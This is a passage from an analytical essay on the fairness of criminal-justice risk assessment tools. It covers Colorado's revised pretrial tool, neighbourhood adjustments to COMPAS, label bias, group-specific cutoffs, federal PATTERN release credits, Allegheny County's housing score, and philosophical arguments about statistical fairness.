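Other places that borrowed the tool have made different choices. The *VPRAI Instruction Manual* (2021) used in Siskiyou County, California, still lists residence among the subjects to ask about. Riverside County, also in California, built a five-item version, and one item is whether the defendant has lived at their current address for more than a year. According to Community Resources for Justice's *Riverside Pretrial Assistance to California* (2017), 13% of the low-risk group failed, 27% of the moderate group and 43% of the high group, and the tool sorted White people and people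 of colour equally well. That result is for all five items together, so the residence question could still work worse for one group. Palm Beach County, Florida, adopted the revised Virginia tool and hired Florida State University (2021) to test whether the tool's predictions were neutral by race and gender among local defendants.

### Colorado's revision

Colorado's revision of the CPAT, which had given points for lacking a phone or a home, is better documented. Terranova and Ward built an eleven-item replacement that included employment and time at the current residence, and tried it in seven counties in the winter of 2018–19. They also tested a six-item version that officers could fill in from court and police records without an interview.

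The AUC for predicting a new arrest or a missed court date was 0.65 for the eleven-item tool, 0.62 for the records-only tool and 0.60 for the original. For new arrests alone, all three were between 0.56 and 0.59, not far above chance. Terranova and Ward then reduced the eleven items to the four strongest predictors: an arrest in the past year, any missed court date, a missed court date in the past year, and an earlier arrest for violence. The AUC was 0.67 with either the four items or all eleven, so on this measure the questions about home and work added nothing to the record. Defendants' answers were also hard to check. Officers recorded 792 attempts to confirm them with someone who knew the defendant, and 7% succeeded.

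The revision also narrowed the racial gap in errors. In the main comparison sample, the eleven-item tool labelled 37% of the Black defendants who did not fail as higher risk, compared with 24% of the White defendants who did not fail. Different base rates could explain little of this gap, because Black and White defendants failed at almost the same rates, 30% and 31%. After Terranova and Ward removed the items on violent arrests and time at residence, the false positive rates were 34% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants. In a separate test sample, the final tool's false positive rate was lower for Black defendants (13%) than for White defendants (19%), but that sample had only 82 Black defendants, so the reversal may be due to chance. The Colorado results suggest that when two groups fail at similar rates, choosing items carefully can remove much of the difference in errors.

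In the main sample, 43% of homeless defendants had a new arrest or missed court, compared with 30% of housed defendants. The table shows each version's error rates for the two groups.

| Version of the tool | False positives, homeless | False positives, housed | False negatives, homeless | False negatives, housed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without violent arrests | 60% | 31% | 26% | 45% |
| Also without time at residence | 46% | 26% | 40% | 53% |
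| Also without employment | 32% | 21% | 51% | 63% |
| Final tool, separate test sample | 36% | 15% | 48% | 57% |

Dropping the residence question reduced the difference in false positive rates between homeless and housed defendants from 29 to 20 percentage points. Part of that reduction came from raising the cutoff from 9 points to 11 at the same time, so that the tool labelled fewer people in both groups as higher risk. The error rates and failure rates imply that the share labelled higher risk fell from about 66% to 52% of homeless defendants and from 38% to 32% of housed ones.

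Terranova and Ward kept the employment question because, they wrote, dropping it as well would widen the difference in false negative rates. But in their figures, the difference was 13 percentage points with the question and 12 without it. Without the question, the tool missed about 10 percentage points more of the failures in each group, as one would expect after removing a two-point item without lowering the cutoff. The case for keeping the question is therefore weaker than their decision suggests. In its favour, the interviewers counted more than paid work. Students, retired people, stay-at-home parents and people on disability benefit could answer yes, and they did no worse than people with jobs.

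Among defendants in the test sample who did not fail, the final tool labelled 36% of homeless people and 15% of housed people as higher risk. Only 44 of these defendants were homeless, so the true difference is probably somewhere between about 6 and 36 points.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the criminal record. On the eleven-item tool, homeless defendants scored 3.3 points higher on average than housed ones. The residence question was worth one point and the employment question two. Among people who did not fail, homeless defendants were 75 percentage points more likely than housed ones to get points on the residence question and 40 percentage points more likely to get them on the employment question. Together, the two questions would account for about 1.5 of the 3.3 points. The rest has to come from the other items, including arrests, warrants and missed hearings.

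Housing enters a score indirectly in this way, which explains why the records-only tool did not help. Terranova and Ward found that it did not meaningfully improve the balance of errors between groups. Two of the tool's six items are about missed court dates, and they carry 6 of its 16 points. Staff told the researchers that the courts sometimes record a missed date for a defendant who was in custody elsewhere or who arrived late.

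### Adding facts about the neighbourhood

Some researchers want to add neighbourhood data to the score instead. Sevigny and colleagues argue that a score based only on a person's record treats the results of heavy policing as personal traits, and that neighbourhood data could correct for this. They tested the idea with Georgia parolees in a forecasting competition run by the National Institute of Justice.

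Their statistical method, the lasso, shrinks the weight of weak predictors to zero. The 12 neighbourhood measures left in the model all had small weights. The largest, for the number of jails and prisons per head, was less than a quarter of the weight for being aged 18 to 22. The researchers also included each parolee's race as a candidate predictor, and the lasso gave it a weight of zero. They did not report a model without the neighbourhood measures, so the gain in accuracy from adding them is unknown.

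The entry's fairness results are hard to use. The competition multiplied a measure of accuracy by one minus the difference between Black and White false positive rates. The final scores imply no difference for men and a difference of 66 percentage points for women. Some of the preliminary scores are negative, which that formula cannot produce.

Jabri's *Predictive Power at What Cost?* (2019) matched the addresses of 4,775 male defendants in Broward County to census tracts, which are areas of a few thousand people, and estimated how strongly COMPAS scores were related to neighbourhood after controlling for age, criminal record and charge. Moving from a tract at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed the score about as much as nearly four prior offences. Neighbourhood differences accounted for 19% to 24% of the gap in scores between Black and White defendants.

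Jabri then used half of the sample to estimate how a tract's racial mix, poverty, education and labour force participation affect the score, and subtracted that effect from the scores of the other half. The number of people labelled higher risk stayed about the same, so the exercise shows who moves in and out of the label.

| | COMPAS score | Neighbourhood part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, everyone | 62.8% | 62.5% |
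| False positive rate, Black | 50.7% | 47.5% |
| False positive rate, White | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| False negative rate, Black | 28.1% | 29.9% |
| False negative rate, White | 54.2% | 49.0% |

Removing the neighbourhood part of the score lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, or about seven more wrong predictions in the half of the sample that Jabri tested. The gap in false positive rates between Black and White defendants narrowed from 29 points to 20. At the rearrest rates in Jabri's data (41% for Black men and 30% for White men), the score would wrongly label 19 fewer of every 1,000 Black defendants as higher risk and miss 7 more who were later rearrested. Of every 1,000 White defendants, it would wrongly label 36 more as higher risk and miss 16 fewer who were later rearrested. The gap narrows partly because the score becomes less accurate for White defendants.

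The main weakness is that Jabri did not have defendants' answers about their friends, drug use or work, which probably differ between neighbourhoods. Subtracting the neighbourhood effect may therefore also remove some of the effect of those answers, so the result is better read as the effect of removing everything in the score that varies with a person's address. Dropping a single question about the neighbourhood might have a much smaller effect.

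Extra questions about a person's own circumstances may be more useful than facts about their area. *Advancing pretrial assessments* describes a tool developed from the records of 28,147 defendants that combines criminal history with factors that can change, uses models that take account of gender and predicts seven outcomes. It was more accurate than the VPRAI, the PSA and an Ohio tool, and predicted about equally well across racial groups. The comparison does not show how much the changeable factors contributed, because the tool's design changed several things and a tool fitted to one population will usually do better there than tools from elsewhere.

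### When a better forecast of arrest is a worse forecast of crime

So far accuracy has meant predicting recorded events, above all arrests. Adding information to a risk score can make it worse at predicting crime, even when the score becomes better at predicting arrests. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows when this happens.

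The two people in the earlier example each have two past arrests, but the one from a heavily policed area has committed about 10 offences and the one from a lightly policed area about 20. If people's offending moves halfway towards an average of 10 offences over the next few years, the first person will commit 10 and the second 15. The first can then expect 2 new arrests and the second 1.5. A model that uses location will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, and a court that reads this as a forecast of crime will treat the wrong person as the greater risk. A model that ignores location will rate the two equally, which is also wrong, but less so.

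The general result can be derived in a few steps. Call the prediction that uses neighbourhood the complex one and the prediction that leaves it out the simple one. Both are averages of future arrests, so among people with the same record, the simple prediction equals the average of the complex ones. Both therefore miss the true rate of offending by the same amount on average, and the difference in their squared errors depends only on how the complex prediction varies among those people:

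extra error of the complex prediction = Var(complex | record) − 2 × Cov(complex, offending | record)

If, among people with the same record, those with higher complex predictions do not offend more, the covariance is zero or negative. Since the variance is never negative, the complex prediction is then at least as bad as the simple one. This is the condition in the paper's theorem, but it is stricter than necessary. By the formula, adding neighbourhood makes the forecast worse whenever the covariance is less than half the variance, so knowing that people in an area offend slightly more is not enough to justify including it. If arrests differed from offending only by random noise, extra information would generally help.

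Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared two risk models using data on 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The simple model used age and past arrests, and the complex model also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody has a record of all the offences these people went on to commit, so the researchers simulated them under different assumptions. The simple model had the higher AUC when people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record, and the complex model did when they were sufficiently more likely to offend.

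The choice therefore depends on how far arrests reflect offending rather than policing, which arrest data cannot show. The neighbourhood studies described earlier linked disadvantage to violence as well as to drug arrests, so the answer may differ by type of crime. Adding neighbourhood is easier to defend in a score for violent reoffending than in one for any new arrest. Similarly, an item on homelessness may improve a forecast of arrest, but it will partly measure contact with the police.

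Adding facts about the neighbourhood to a risk score may not correct for heavy policing. Correcting for it would mean giving less weight to arrests made in heavily policed places, but a model trained to predict arrests gives them more weight, because people there are more likely to be arrested again.

### A different cutoff for each group

Changing the cutoff changes who gets a higher-risk label but leaves the scores unchanged. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people have perfectly calibrated scores.

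| Chance of a new arrest | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 520 |
| 40% | 300 | 280 |
| 60% | 500 | 200 |

If a court labels everyone at 40% or above as higher risk, the false positive rate is 70% in group A (380 of the 540 people with no new arrest) and 37% in group B (248 of 664). Raising the cutoff for group A to 60% lowers its false positive rate to 37% as well.

The drawback is that people with the same risk are no longer treated the same. The 300 people in group A with a 40% chance of a new arrest lose the label, while the 280 people in group B with the same chance keep it. The scores are still calibrated, but the label is not, because 60% of the people labeled in group A will have a new arrest, compared with 48% in group B. The court would also release 120 more people who will be arrested again. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, whose research Jabri describes, used Broward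 data to show that rules of this kind reduce public safety.

Label bias is an argument for separate cutoffs. If police arrest people in group A more readily, a 40% chance of arrest in that group may correspond to less crime than a 40% chance in group B. A higher cutoff for group A could then treat people with an equal risk of offending more equally. But the size of the adjustment is hard to set because it depends on offences that nobody recorded. A court that made the adjustment too large would favour group A, and it could not rule this out using its own data.

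In the United States, the law probably rules out race-based cutoffs. Jabri cites Starr, who reports a general consensus that using race in these scores would be unconstitutional. Starr also notes that the Supreme Court has rejected using a group's tendencies to infer an individual's characteristics where the Constitution otherwise forbids it. Separate treatment by sex is common, however. COMPAS has separate models for men and women, and the federal prison scale has separate cut points.

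Housing status gets much weaker constitutional protection than race, so a court could more easily defend a higher cutoff for homeless defendants than one based on race. The aim would be to offset the points that homelessness adds through a defendant's record. None of the studies here tested such a rule. It would also mean releasing people with a higher measured chance of missing court, so it would make most sense alongside help getting to court.

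### What happened where courts used scores

Comparing a score's errors does not show who goes to jail, because a judge can ignore the score. Critics often confuse two problems. Test bias means that the score predicts differently for different groups. Disparate impact means that using the score leads to harsher outcomes for one group than the courts would otherwise have produced. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a review of six pretrial tools, provides evidence only about test bias. It found that accuracy was generally similar across racial groups, though three comparisons showed notably lower accuracy for defendants of colour.

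*Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments* (Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent, 2024) reviews research on what happens when courts and agencies use the tools. A search up to July 2023 found 21 articles on 13 instruments. Ten articles found that adopting an instrument neither created nor worsened racial disparities, eight found that disparities shrank, and three found a disparate impact. Only one of those three had its methods rated strong.

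These results are evidence against the claim that risk scores usually make the courts more unequal. Judges without a score already treated Black and White defendants differently, so a score's effect has to be measured against those earlier decisions. Suppose judges detained 50% of Black and 40% of White defendants before adopting a score, and 40% and 32% afterward. The tool would still look discriminatory to someone who saw only the later figures. The gap would have narrowed from 10 percentage points to 8, though Black defendants would still be 1.25 times as likely as White defendants to be in jail.

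The example also shows why it matters which kind of reduction a study reports. An earlier review by Viljoen and colleagues found six studies. In five, fewer people from minority groups ended up in detention or another restrictive placement after an agency adopted a tool. Their placement rate fell by more than the rate for White people in only two studies.

Few of the 21 articles compared the same courts before and after they adopted a tool, which Lawson and colleagues consider the best design, and most covered only pretrial decisions. The MacArthur Foundation paid for the review and has also funded the adoption of pretrial tools, including Palm Beach County's. The most important limit here is that the review compares using a score with not using one, so it does not show whether a revised score leads to different decisions from the old one. Terranova and Ward did not test that in Colorado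 either, so the revision's effect on the number of homeless people in jail there is unknown.

### What no change to the score can do

Changing a risk score can affect the base rate only by changing the decisions that follow. Jabri cites research showing that pretrial detention reduces people's later formal employment and use of government benefits. If losing a job or income makes a new arrest more likely, a label that leads to detention could help cause the arrest it predicts.

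This effect is small even under generous assumptions. Suppose that the court jails everyone with a higher-risk label and that time in jail raises each person's chance of a later arrest by 10 percentage points. By Jabri's figures, removing the neighbourhood part of COMPAS would give that label to 26 fewer of every 1,000 Black defendants and 52 more of every 1,000 White defendants. This would prevent about 3 new arrests per 1,000 Black defendants, lowering their rearrest rate from 41.4% to 41.1%, and raise the rate for White defendants from 29.9% to 30.4%. The racial gap would shrink from 11.5 points to 10.7, mostly because more White people would be arrested again.

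A court could do better by raising the cutoff for everyone or responding less harshly to a high score, and so detaining fewer people in both groups. But those are decisions about how much risk to accept, and a court could make them with the old score too.

The Pretrial Justice Institute published the 2013 manual for Colorado's original tool but has since given up on revising such instruments. Its 2020 paper *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* argues that even a tool redesigned to predict deliberate flight could not do so accurately enough to justify taking away someone's liberty. It says that people in low-paid jobs miss court because they would lose pay or risk their job, or because they lack childcare or reliable transport, and that dealing with those obstacles could raise attendance. The objection to detaining people on weak forecasts applies less to some other uses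 of a score, such as identifying who is likely to miss a hearing and sending a car for them.

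## Should risk scores restrict people or direct help to them?

The same forecast can lead to opposite decisions. When a defendant is homeless, a judge can treat the higher chance of a missed hearing as a reason for jail, while a pretrial officer can treat it as a reason to offer a bed or a lift to court. The choice also changes which error is worse. If a high score leads to jail, the worse error is a false positive, because someone who would have come to court is jailed. If it leads to a lift, a false positive wastes a taxi fare, and the worse error is a false negative, because someone who needed the lift doesn't get it.

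How a risk score is used also determines whom its errors hurt. In Broward County, false positives were more common among Black defendants, which is a serious problem if a high-risk label leads to detention. False negatives were more common among White defendants, who would have missed out more often if the county had used the label to offer housing or job help.

This applies only to help that people can refuse. A drug programme that a court orders as a condition of release is closer to a restriction, because missing a session can lead to jail.

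### The case for studying interventions

In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) argue that the dispute over error rates assumes the wrong purpose for risk scores. A tool that only forecasts, they write, can help a court decide whom not to release but gives little idea of what would lower anyone's risk. Most tools now in use are also supposed to guide treatment, but their designers still choose items by regression, which selects whatever predicts rearrest, whether or not it is a cause.

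In an example from the researchers Prins and Reich, heavy policing leads to more arrests and also makes people resent the police. A questionnaire records the resentment as an antisocial attitude, which predicts rearrest. Staff then send people on a course to change their attitudes, but the patrols and arrests continue.

Prins and Reich also distinguish the causes of crime from the causes of differences between individuals. A condition that nearly everyone shares can cause much of the crime and still be of little use for prediction. Suppose 95% of the people a court assesses are poor, and that poverty raises the chance of a new arrest from 20% to 40%. The overall rate is 39%, and ending poverty would cut it to 20%. But a score based only on whether someone is poor would have an AUC of about 0.52, barely better than chance. So home and work may still matter even when questions about them add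 no accuracy, as in Colorado.

Barabas and colleagues propose using statistical models to suggest possible causes and then testing them in randomised trials, as medicine does with drugs. They cite a survey in which only 16% of evaluations of American criminal justice programmes were randomised. The Denver housing lottery and the New York jobs lottery are the kind of study they want.

The main reply is that someone still has to allocate scarce help. Denver's lottery had about two entrants for every place, and proof that the programme works doesn't show who should get the next vacant flat. Courts also have to decide whom to release tonight and can't wait five years for what researchers may find.

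A forecast is sometimes enough to make a decision. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, give the example of carrying an umbrella. We already know that umbrellas keep off the rain, so we only need to know whether it will rain. The same is true of detention if the court cares only about the next hearing, since a defendant in jail can't run away. But if the court also cares about later crime, the judge needs to know how detention affects reoffending, as well as the defendant's risk if released. Barabas and colleagues cite research in which high bail, which often leads to detention, increased reoffending in the long run.

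### What judges do with a score

Even when the score is the same, judges may treat rich and poor defendants differently. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave 340 judges with sentencing experience a written case about a man convicted of a drug offence. Each judge read one of four versions, chosen at random, and sentenced the man to probation, jail or prison. In two versions he was a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school, and in the other two he was a computer technician with a degree. One version of each pair included risk assessment results, which were the same for both men.

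The table shows the probability of a jail or prison sentence. The figures come from Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary that quotes the article at length.

| | Poorer defendant | More affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| No risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

Judges were more lenient with the poorer man when they didn't have the risk information and harsher on him when they did. The average jailing rate for the two men hardly changed (52.7% and 52.8%), so the information changed who went to jail, with almost no effect on how many.

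Skeem and colleagues suggest that judges weigh blame for the past against danger in the future. Poverty may make a defendant seem less to blame for a crime but more likely to commit another. Seeing a risk assessment could shift a judge's attention from blame to danger. This is a hypothesis, because the experiment didn't measure what the judges were thinking.

The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. If each version went to about 85 judges, the swing of 30.5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 21 points. The researchers also chose a case in which either probation or prison would be reasonable, because a defendant's background is most likely to sway a judge in such cases. They warn that the effect is probably weaker in a real courtroom, where judges have more information.

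The judges' knowledge of the man's circumstances was enough by itself to produce the gap, which complicates the advice to remove questions about housing and work from a score. An agency that wants to use a score to direct help will therefore do less harm if it gives the score to the caseworker and keeps it out of the sentencing file.

### Release credits in federal prisons

The First Step Act of 2018 uses assessments both to restrict people and to help them. The Federal Bureau of Prisons estimates each prisoner's risk with PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, and records their needs with a separate tool, SPARC-13. According to *Federal Prisons* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit, PATTERN has 15 factors, 11 of which, such as misconduct and completed programmes, can change during a sentence. Age counts heavily. On the general scale, a man aged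 26 to 29 gets 28 points, which fall to 21 when he turns 30.

The Justice Department changed the cutoffs in 2022 to try to reduce racial disparities. High risk for men now starts at 55 points on the general scale, compared with 44 under the older cutoffs. A man with 31 points, who used to be classified as medium risk, is now classified as low risk.

SPARC-13 covers thirteen needs, including work, education, substance use, mental health and poverty. Housing and food are not among them.

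People with certain convictions, including many for violent or sexual offences, can't earn release credits. Others earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, or 15 if they stay at minimum or low risk over two assessments in a row. The first 365 days of credit let people start supervised release earlier, and any further credit lets them move earlier to a halfway house or home confinement. People at medium or high risk can earn credits but can't use them unless they lower their risk level or a warden approves a petition.

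Suppose two men each spend 900 days earning credits, one at low risk and the other at medium risk. Ignoring the first few months, when both earn at the lower rate, the low-risk man earns 450 days. He can leave prison a year early and spend up to another 85 days in a halfway house or at home. The medium-risk man earns 300 days and probably can't use any of them, because the Bureau approved only 36 of the 304 petitions it received between February 2023 and February 2025, none from a high-risk prisoner.

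This is hard to reconcile with the principle behind the Bureau's programmes that people at higher risk should get help first. Those people have less reason to take part if they expect never to use the credits.

Errors in PATTERN therefore affect how long people stay in prison. The National Institute of Justice commissioned a check of the tool against outcomes for people released in fiscal year 2019. GAO reports that in this check, PATTERN overpredicted general recidivism by more than 6% for Black men and 8% for Black women, relative to White people of the same sex. It underpredicted for Native American men by nearly 13%. The overprediction makes Black prisoners near a cut point more likely to lose the use of their credits because of an error in the tool. The error for Black people ran the other way in Broward County, where Black defendants had slightly more new arrests than White defendants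 with the same score.

In an essay in the Mississippi Free Press, the philosophers Duncan Purves and Jeremy Davis propose including race in PATTERN to correct such errors. They argue that this could help Black prisoners without hurting White ones, because one person's credits don't reduce anyone else's. That is true of credits towards supervised release, which doesn't require a bed, but it is less clear for halfway houses. GAO found that 71% of the people who could have moved to a halfway house or home confinement in the last nine months of 2024 didn't get all the time they had earned. Staff at all four prisons GAO visited blamed a shortage of beds, though officials at the Bureau's reentry branch said there was no significant national backlog.

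The help the Act promises has been slower to arrive. At the end of 2024, prisoners had an average of nearly five recorded needs each, and about two-thirds had a need related to work. But 23% of people in federal prison in March 2024 had completed no programme or activity since the start of 2022, and almost half of them had been in prison for at least three years. A Justice Department review found that, on average, 95% of people with a given need were not in a programme for it. The Bureau objects that the review counted participants on a single day, and some programmes are only for people close to release. But ten of the sixteen prisoners whose files the auditors read had waited more than two years for at least one programme.

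The Bureau applies the law so that prisoners keep earning credits even when there aren't enough programmes, as long as they complete their self-assessments, don't refuse a recommended programme and meet a few other conditions. This protects them from losing credits because of staff shortages, but it also means that someone can go home early without having had any help.

The Bureau applied all the credits due towards supervised release for 98% of the people whose records GAO checked, so the Act does shorten time in prison. We don't yet know whether it reduces reoffending, and by September 2025 the Bureau had finished evaluating only 2 of its 48 main programmes. In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office to manage the credits and expand programmes.

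### A score that puts people in line for housing

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a score since August 2020 to decide which homeless people to help first. The Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) uses county records to estimate how likely a person is, within a year, to spend time in jail, to enter hospital for mental health or addiction treatment, and to visit an emergency room at least four times. It combines the three estimates into a score from 1 to 10. A higher score moves a person up the waiting list, so a jail record that would count against someone in court can help them get a home.

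The county had previously used the VI-SPDAT, a 45-minute interview about topics such as drug use and mental illness, which tended to give White clients higher scores than Black clients. In *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) analysed 6,542 assessments of single adults from 2018 to 2022 to test whether the new tool narrowed the racial gap in who got help. They counted people as served if a housing programme enrolled them, though enrolment doesn't always mean moving into a home.

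| Share served | Black clients | White clients | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AHA | 14.5% | 17.6% | 3.1 |
| After the AHA | 19.5% | 23.3% | 3.8 |

The new scores were similar for Black and White clients, and staff followed them more closely, but White clients were still more likely to get help.

One reason is a second questionnaire, a shorter set of questions from the old interview that staff ask when the county has too little data on someone, for example because they recently moved there. The person's place in line depends on whichever score is higher, so answering the questions can move them up but never down. Staff used the questionnaire for 24.5% of White clients and 11.8% of Black clients. The difference arose mainly because the county had better records on Black clients. Among people who answered it, programmes enrolled 30.0% of White clients and 15.4% of Black clients.

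Going by these figures, the rates among everyone else were about 21% for White clients and 20% for Black clients. Nearly three points of the 3.8-point gap are therefore linked to the questionnaire. The questionnaire may not have caused that difference, since only 399 people answered it and they differed from the rest in other ways.

Eligibility rules also matter, because a high score alone doesn't qualify anyone for a programme. White clients were more likely to be chronically homeless or to have a disability, both of which can help someone qualify for housing. Black clients were more likely to be veterans, which can also help, but veterans were a small share of both groups.

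The pandemic began a few months before the change and brought new funding and rules, so the rise in help for everyone may have little to do with the AHA. One of the four researchers led the tool's development, but that gives her no obvious reason to report that the gap persisted.

Bias in arrest data could work differently here than in court. If police arrest Black residents more readily, a model that predicts jail will rate them as higher risk, and in Allegheny County that would put them nearer the front of the line for housing. Someone who sleeps in a car and avoids the police and the hospital may get a low score despite needing a home just as much.

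### Better targeting or more places

The AHA ranks people by what is likely to happen to them, which may not be the same as how much a home would help. Raji and colleagues distinguish these two ways of allocating help. For a programme that aims to prevent rearrest, they rank people by

risk: P(rearrest without help | X)

benefit: P(rearrest without help | X) − P(rearrest with help | X)

where X is what the agency knows about a person. The two rankings can differ a lot. Suppose 1,000 people leave jail and a programme has 100 places.

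| Group | People | Rearrest without help | Rearrest with help | Arrests prevented per 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 500 | 20% | 16% | 4 |
| Medium risk | 300 | 45% | 30% | 15 |
| High risk | 200 | 75% | 70% | 5 |

The programme keeps 5 people from being rearrested if it takes those at highest risk, and 15 if it takes those who would benefit most. A lottery among all 1,000 would keep 7.5 from being rearrested on average, so in this case selecting people by risk does worse than selecting them at random, even if the risk score is perfectly accurate.

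An agency may still prefer to help the people at highest risk, because they are often the worst off. That is a reasonable choice but a moral one, and Raji and colleagues want agencies to make it openly instead of accepting whatever choice is built into the tool they bought.

Adding places can do more than improving the forecast. A lottery for 200 places would prevent 15 rearrests, the same number as 100 perfectly targeted places. Helping all 1,000 people would prevent 75 and make ranking unnecessary. Raji and colleagues cite recent work by Juan Carlos Perdomo and others in which expanding access improved welfare more than better predictions did. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that agencies often use a model to ration help when more resources might serve their goals better.

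Whether to buy a better model or more places depends on what each costs. Suppose the programme's current model gives 60 of the 100 places to medium-risk people and 40 to low-risk people, which prevents 10.6 rearrests. A better model that gives 80 places to medium-risk people would prevent 12.8. The agency could get the same gain by keeping the old model and adding about 21 places, which would cost roughly $250,000 to $325,000 a year at Denver's prices for supportive housing. The better model is the better buy if it costs less than that. Text reminders about court dates are so cheap that it would usually make more sense to send them to everyone.

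Directing help to the people who would benefit most also requires knowing who they are, and the evidence is thin for people leaving jail or prison. The job trials had conflicting results on whether people with long records gain more. The information can also go out of date. If a county houses its homeless defendants and their arrests fall, a model trained on the new records may treat homelessness as a minor risk factor, and the county might then stop offering the housing that reduced the arrests.

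A forecast also helps only if staff act on it. Liu and colleagues describe a trial in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool that suggested which employment programme would help each jobseeker most. By contrast, a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a randomised trial. Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils will drop out had little or no effect.

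When nobody knows who would benefit most, a lottery among eligible people is a defensible way to allocate places. It treats people with equal claims equally and gives researchers a comparison group, as it did in Denver.

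## Does fairness require changing social conditions?

The answer depends partly on what "fairness" covers. Some philosophers apply it only to the prediction, or to the rule a court follows, so they think an accurate score can be fair in an unjust society. Others apply it to everything that brings a person into court and everything that happens to them afterwards. But several defenders of the narrow meaning also want large social reforms, so the two groups disagree less about housing and work than about what a court may do with a score before those reforms happen.

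### Can an accurate score be unfair?

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which 40 people each hold a biased coin labelled with its chance of landing heads. They go at random into two rooms. An algorithm reads each label, uses that number as the person's score, and predicts heads for anyone above 0.5. No other method could predict better, and a person's room doesn't affect their score. In room A, 12 people hold coins marked 0.75 and 8 hold coins marked 0.125. In room B, 10 people hold coins marked 0.6 and 10 hold coins marked 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, half the people in each room get heads.

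| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positives, among those who get tails | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negatives, among those who get heads | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct predictions of heads | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50-50 and so harder to predict. Hedden concludes that fairness can't require equal error rates, since this algorithm's error rates are unequal and it treats nobody unfairly. Of the eleven statistical criteria he examines, only calibration passes this test. His example also suggests that better social conditions might not settle the dispute over COMPAS, because equal base rates make equal error rates possible but don't guarantee them. In Colorado, the draft tool's errors differed by race even though failure rates were nearly the same.

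*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises an objection to Hedden, which holds that morally distinct kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. A coin's label gives that coin's own chance, whereas a COMPAS score is an estimate based on what happened to other people with similar answers, and those answers may depend on where a person grew up. Hedden accepts that race, unlike the rooms in his example, has shaped people's lives and been a basis for oppression. He replies that one fair algorithm that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness doesn't require it. His logic is sound, but it leaves open how often unequal error rates in real courts result from unfairness, and Hedden allows that they can be evidence of it. Lippert-Rasmussen also questions calibration, arguing in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that people don't usually regard a lack of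 it as proof of unfair bias in hiring.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, reaches a conclusion close to Hedden's by asking what a defendant could reasonably complain about. Suppose a teacher marks essays for two classes, and one in five of the Bs in each class should have been an A. In the stronger class, 20 students deserve an A and 2 of them (10%) get a B. In the weaker class, 10 deserve an A and 4 of them (40%) get a B. A student in the weaker class who wrongly got a B can complain about the mistake, but Long argues that the student can't complain about being in that class, because the teacher would have marked the same essay the same way in the other one.

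The comparison works because changing classes leaves the essay as it was, but race may have affected what is in a defendant's file. A Black defendant with no new arrest could accept that a White defendant with the same record would have got the same score, and still object that if they had been White, police would probably have stopped them less often and their record would be shorter. Much of the case for a wider idea of fairness starts from this complaint, which Long's argument doesn't answer because it takes the record as given.

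Long himself thinks the cutoff matters more than the error rates. If a court wants to do the most good on average, it should detain a person only when the chance of a new arrest is above

p* = (TN − FP) / [(TN − FP) + (TP − FN)]

TN is the value of releasing someone who would have had no new arrest, and FP is the value of jailing that person. TP is the value of jailing someone who would have had a new arrest, and FN is the value of releasing them. Suppose jailing someone needlessly is three times as bad as a release that ends in an arrest. The cutoff is then 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. About three-quarters of Broward County's high band had a new arrest within two years, and fewer would have had one during the shorter wait for trial. On those values, the county should jail few people, if any, on the basis of a score. Long adds that if jail does more harm to Black defendants, they may need a higher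 cutoff. He also thinks abolishing most pretrial detention is plausibly the fairest course, so although he defends calibrated scores, he does not defend how courts use them.

Mayson (2019) argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that editing the algorithm achieves little because prediction assumes that patterns in past data will continue. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, any accurate forecast of arrests will be higher for them. Throwing out the algorithm wouldn't help, she says, because judges would still make predictions from their own experience, and the racial gap would be harder to see.

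Her position is still demanding. She says that if the data don't fairly represent who commits serious crime, a court has no basis for predicting serious crime, and it may not predict "any arrest" instead just because arrests are easier to count. Courts that accepted this would have to give up scores that predict any new arrest, including the general recidivism score at the centre of the Broward dispute.

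### Fairness as a feature of the whole process

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks it is a mistake to look only at the moment of decision. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), he gives the example of a college that admits students strictly on grades and test scores. The college treats like applicants alike, but if Black children went to worse schools, it carries that inequality into the next generation. Green calls this approach formal fairness. He calls the alternative substantive fairness, which judges an algorithm by whether using it helps to end the conditions that keep some groups below others. He recommends reducing both the disparities that feed into a decision and the harm to people the decision goes against.

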